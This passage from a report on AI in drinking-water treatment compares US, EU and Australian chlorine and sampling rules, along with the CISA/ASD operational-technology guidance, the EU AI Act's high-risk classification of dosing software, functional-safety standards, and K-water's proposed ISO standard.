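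The EU's Drinking Water Directive of 2020 sets no minimum chlorine residual. It requires suppliers to make sure that disinfection works and to keep by-products as low as possible without weakening it. The number of samples depends on the volume supplied. For the example plant's 12,000 cubic metres a day, the formula for routine tests, which cover bacteria, pH and any aluminium or iron from the coagulant, is

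4 + 3 × 11 = 37 samples a year

The directive requires only four samples a year for the full list, which includes lead and trihalomethanes. A plant of this size must measure turbidity continuously. The directive leaves operators' qualifications to the member states.

Australia's national guidelines are binding only where a state or a licence requires compliance. New South Wales requires each supplier to follow a quality assurance programme, and its health department sets the minimum CT of 15 mg·min/L used throughout the examples. For the example plant, that limit is stricter than the US minimum residual.

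The table applies limits from all three places to slow dosing errors.

| Slow dosing error | United States | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine residual falls to 0.4 mg/L over 60 days | Above the 0.2 mg/L minimum | No minimum residual | Below the New South Wales CT limit after day 50 |
| Trihalomethanes rise from 65 to 84 µg/L | Annual average passes 80 after nine months | Below 100 | Below 250 |
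| Fluoride at 1.0 mg/L instead of 0.7 | Below 4.0 | Below 1.5, but above Ireland's 0.8 | Below 1.5 |
| pH of 7.6 instead of 8.0 | A breach only if the state has set a higher minimum | Within 6.5 to 9.5 | Within 6.5 to 8.5 |

Most of these errors stay within the limits, so taking more samples would not reveal a breach and would help only someone looking for a trend.

The pH error is more worrying because its main effect is dissolved lead, which utilities sample least. US systems normally test for lead at the tap every six months, but those with good results may test as rarely as every three years. Suppose a European supplier tests four randomly chosen taps a year in a town where 18 per cent of homes have lead pipes, as in Washington. The chance that none of the four homes has a lead pipe is 0.82⁴, or 45 per cent. US rules reduce this problem by directing sampling to homes with lead pipes,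 although Washington's experience shows that much can still go wrong with 50 samples.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical equipment, including a plant's sensors, pumps and controllers. Although the agencies work mainly on security, much of their advice concerns accidental failure.

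CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that changes to the production process can cause model drift. At a waterworks, a new coagulant supplier would be such a change. They also warn that staff who depend on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. As a remedy, they recommend training staff to check the software's output against other sensors or their own senses.

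The agencies advise operators of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Taken literally, this would rule out controllers that change a dose every few minutes, since nobody could approve every change. But the agencies also describe a more workable arrangement, in which a person steps in when prompted by safety thresholds or readings from an alternative sensor. An alarm that sounds when the readings of two chlorine analysers differ by 0.15 mg/L would meet that description.

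The guidance also tells operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's output falls below a performance or safety standard, but it gives no values. The choice of measurement matters as much as the value, because a threshold on the displayed chlorine residual would miss the drift in the 60-day example, while the seven-day limit on the dose would catch it.

The firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. The language models at K-water and Busan answer questions and help with incidents, so the advice mostly doesn't apply to them. Gwangju's chlorine forecast is less clear, because a language model wrote the program but the program does the calculation, and the advice doesn't cover such code. If staff use the forecast to set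 a dose, they would be wise to test the code as they would any other dosing formula.

The agencies' worked example is software that predicts when a generator needs maintenance. They measure its success by less downtime, lower maintenance costs and better use of equipment. A utility that copied this approach for dosing would need to add measures of water quality, which most dosing vendors now leave out of their published results tables.

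CISA and ASD's ACSC state that the document imposes no requirements and that any action taken under it is voluntary.

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), an April 2026 concept note from the US standards institute NIST, proposes a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, including industrial control systems. ANSI (2026), the body that coordinates US standards, lists example uses that include optimisation systems that "degrade gracefully under adverse conditions" and alert human supervisors. A learned dosing controller with a fallback would fit that example well, but the concept note sets no test for such a controller to pass.

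On 1 May, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released guidance on adopting AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some autonomy. The agencies warn of unexpected behaviour and gaps in accountability. These risks could become relevant to waterworks if agents begin to change setpoints.

The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicted in February that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its announcement gives no probability or method, and Gartner sells advice on the subject, so the prediction is weak evidence of how likely such a failure is. The prediction also concerns a sudden failure. Gartner recommends an override switch, but in a slow dosing error the switch would be of little use until someone had a reason to press it.

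### Water supply in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of water supply. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops the software, must manage the system's risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and monitor the system after sale.

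Two of the Act's requirements are directly relevant to slow dosing errors. The provider of a system that keeps learning must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into the system's later inputs, as happens when a controller retrains on its own doses. The provider must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment adopted on 8 July, delays them for water supply until 2 December 2027 because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

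There is some doubt about when the new provisions on what counts as a safety component will apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*, an entry in a policy tracker, gives 2 August 2028. If that is right, the duties for water supply would apply for eight months before the provisions that clarify who has them take effect.

Software already in use may be exempt from the new obligations for longer. According to the amendment's explanatory text, a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model without new obligations unless the design changes significantly. A learned controller can be retrained every month and set quite different doses while its design stays the same. The text doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a change of design.

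### Is a cost-saving optimiser a safety component?

Consider software that sets the chlorine dose automatically and that its vendor sells as a way to save chemicals. The amended Act offers two tests, and passing either makes the software a safety component:

- its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or
- its failure or malfunction endangers health and safety.

The vendor has a good argument on the first test because the provider determines the intended purpose, and the explanatory text excludes systems intended solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. A new paragraph, Article 6(1a), also exempts systems used only for the "non-safety related aspects" of such tasks.

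But chlorine protects health, so it is hard to argue that the size of the dose is unrelated to safety. The next paragraph, Article 6(1b), also overrides the exemption for any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. In the 60-day example, CT falls to 12, below the level that New South Wales considers safe. Based on the wording alone, this software appears to be a safety component, even if its brochure mentions only financial benefits.

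The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make the answer less certain. On its page of examples, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, the high-risk systems include an AI pressure sensor for drinking water and software that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. Neither sets a dose. The closest comparisons come from other kinds of infrastructure, and they point in different directions:

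| Commission's example | High-risk? | Closest dosing system |
|---|---|---|
| Software that adjusts traffic lights | Yes | A controller that sets the dose directly |
| Traffic analysis that triggers no changes itself | No | A tool that only gives operators information |
| Electricity demand forecasts, with core safety functions handled separately | No | An optimiser with independent disinfection safeguards |

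The vendor can also cite an explanatory passage in the original Act, which describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect people or equipment but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. The Commission relies on this idea when it compares software that detects heavy loads on bridges to an emergency button. A plant can't treat water without setting doses, so on this view a dosing controller is part of normal operation and the low-chlorine shutdown is the safety component. This is probably the best argument for not counting optimisers as safety components. However, it would exempt the software whose errors affect the most people, and it is hard to reconcile with Article 6(1b).

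The electricity example suggests a sensible dividing line, which is whether the controller's failure would endanger anyone. With the fixed-ratio base pump described earlier, CT stays above 15 even if the learned controller cuts its share of the chlorine to zero, so at ordinary chlorine demand its failure doesn't endanger anyone. Without that pump, the same fault takes CT below 15. The case for exempting the controller therefore depends on safeguards that are separate from it, which excludes a shutdown that shares its analyser. Since the provider has to classify the system, it could make independent safeguards a condition of use.

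According to Cuatrecasas, a system's intended purpose is decisive under the draft guidelines, and the system can be high-risk even when humans take part. A tool that recommends chlorine doses could therefore qualify as high-risk, though the case is weaker than for a tool that controls dosing directly.

Another difficulty is specific to slow errors. In the earlier example of a reward that leaves out pH, the controller that cuts the alkali dose is doing what its designers specified, so the vendor could argue that nothing failed or malfunctioned. A court might find that a dosing system has failed if it makes water corrosive, but the Act doesn't state this explicitly.

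McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's commentary, describes the draft guidelines as a "narrow gateway" into the high-risk class for infrastructure. This describes the draft's examples fairly, but the Commission published the draft in May, seven weeks before the EU adopted the amended definition. The final version is due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The general principles in the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that even the final guidelines will not be binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

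For now, an AI system that directly controls the whole chlorine dose without an independent safeguard seems likely to count as high-risk. A system that advises on coagulant dose at a plant that runs its own jar tests probably doesn't. Automatic coagulant dosing falls between these cases because an underdose can let *Cryptosporidium* through, but the filters and turbidity alarms may prevent that. A dosing example in the final guidelines would help vendors and utilities.

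### Functional-safety standards

Engineers already had standards for equipment that people's safety depends on. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. A safety function under IEC 61511 has a sensor, a logic unit that triggers the response, and a final element such as a valve, as the low-chlorine shutdown does.

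The standards rate such functions by safety integrity level. For a function that is needed less than once a year, level 1 means that it fails between one time in ten and one time in a hundred when called on. Each higher level, up to 4, is ten times stricter. The shutdown in the previous section breaks once in five years on average. With yearly tests its chance of failing when needed is 0.1, which narrowly misses level 1. With monthly tests it is

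0.2 × (1/12) ÷ 2 = 0.008

which falls in the range for level 2. The plant would also have to show that it had designed, installed and managed the shutdown properly, because the calculation covers only random breakdowns.

IEC 61511 also calls for the safety system to be separate from the ordinary control system, and it allows at most a tenfold reduction in risk to be credited to a protective layer in the ordinary control system. That cap would apply to a guardrail that runs on the same programmable logic controller as normal dosing, however carefully it was programmed.

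These standards are much better suited to sudden failures than to slow ones. A shutdown set at 0.5 mg/L could meet level 3 and still not trigger when the true residual had slipped from 1.0 to 0.6 mg/L.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 discourages AI inside the safety function, listing artificial intelligence for correcting faults as "not recommended" at safety integrity level 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, distinguishes AI that is part of a safety function, AI outside it that can still affect it indirectly, and AI that is separate enough to have no effect on it. A learned dosing controller belongs in the third group if the shutdown has its own analyser, logic and valve. It belongs in the second group if it shares an analyser with the shutdown and its decisions affect how often anyone recalibrates that analyser.

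The report describes methods but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC intend to add requirements in a further document, TS 22440. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that existing international AI standards are mostly designed for office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. The three AI standards they recommend all concern cybersecurity, so a utility that followed them would still have no test for a slightly wrong dose.

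### K-water's planned standard

K-water hopes to provide a standard written for waterworks. Shin describes a proposed ISO standard on the design and technical evaluation of AI treatment plants, with a target date of 2027. The draft has since passed a vote. The standard would be voluntary unless a regulator adopted it or a buyer wrote it into a contract. Buyers may well require it, since they have little other guidance.

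K-water has more experience operating automatic dosing than almost anyone, so it is well suited to write the standard. It also stands to gain commercially. Shin presents the standard as a way to export the technology to ISO's member countries, and K-water aims to hold ten patents connected with such standards by 2028. Experts from other countries can object during drafting, which offers some protection against a standard that simply describes K-water's product.

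K-water's own performance evaluation covers five items across five processes, which Shin does not name. If the standard measures chemical savings, response time and the share of decisions that the software makes, a plant with a drifting analyser could score well on all three. A more useful evaluation would run the artificial-drift test described earlier on a simulated plant and record how low the true residual falls before the alarm.
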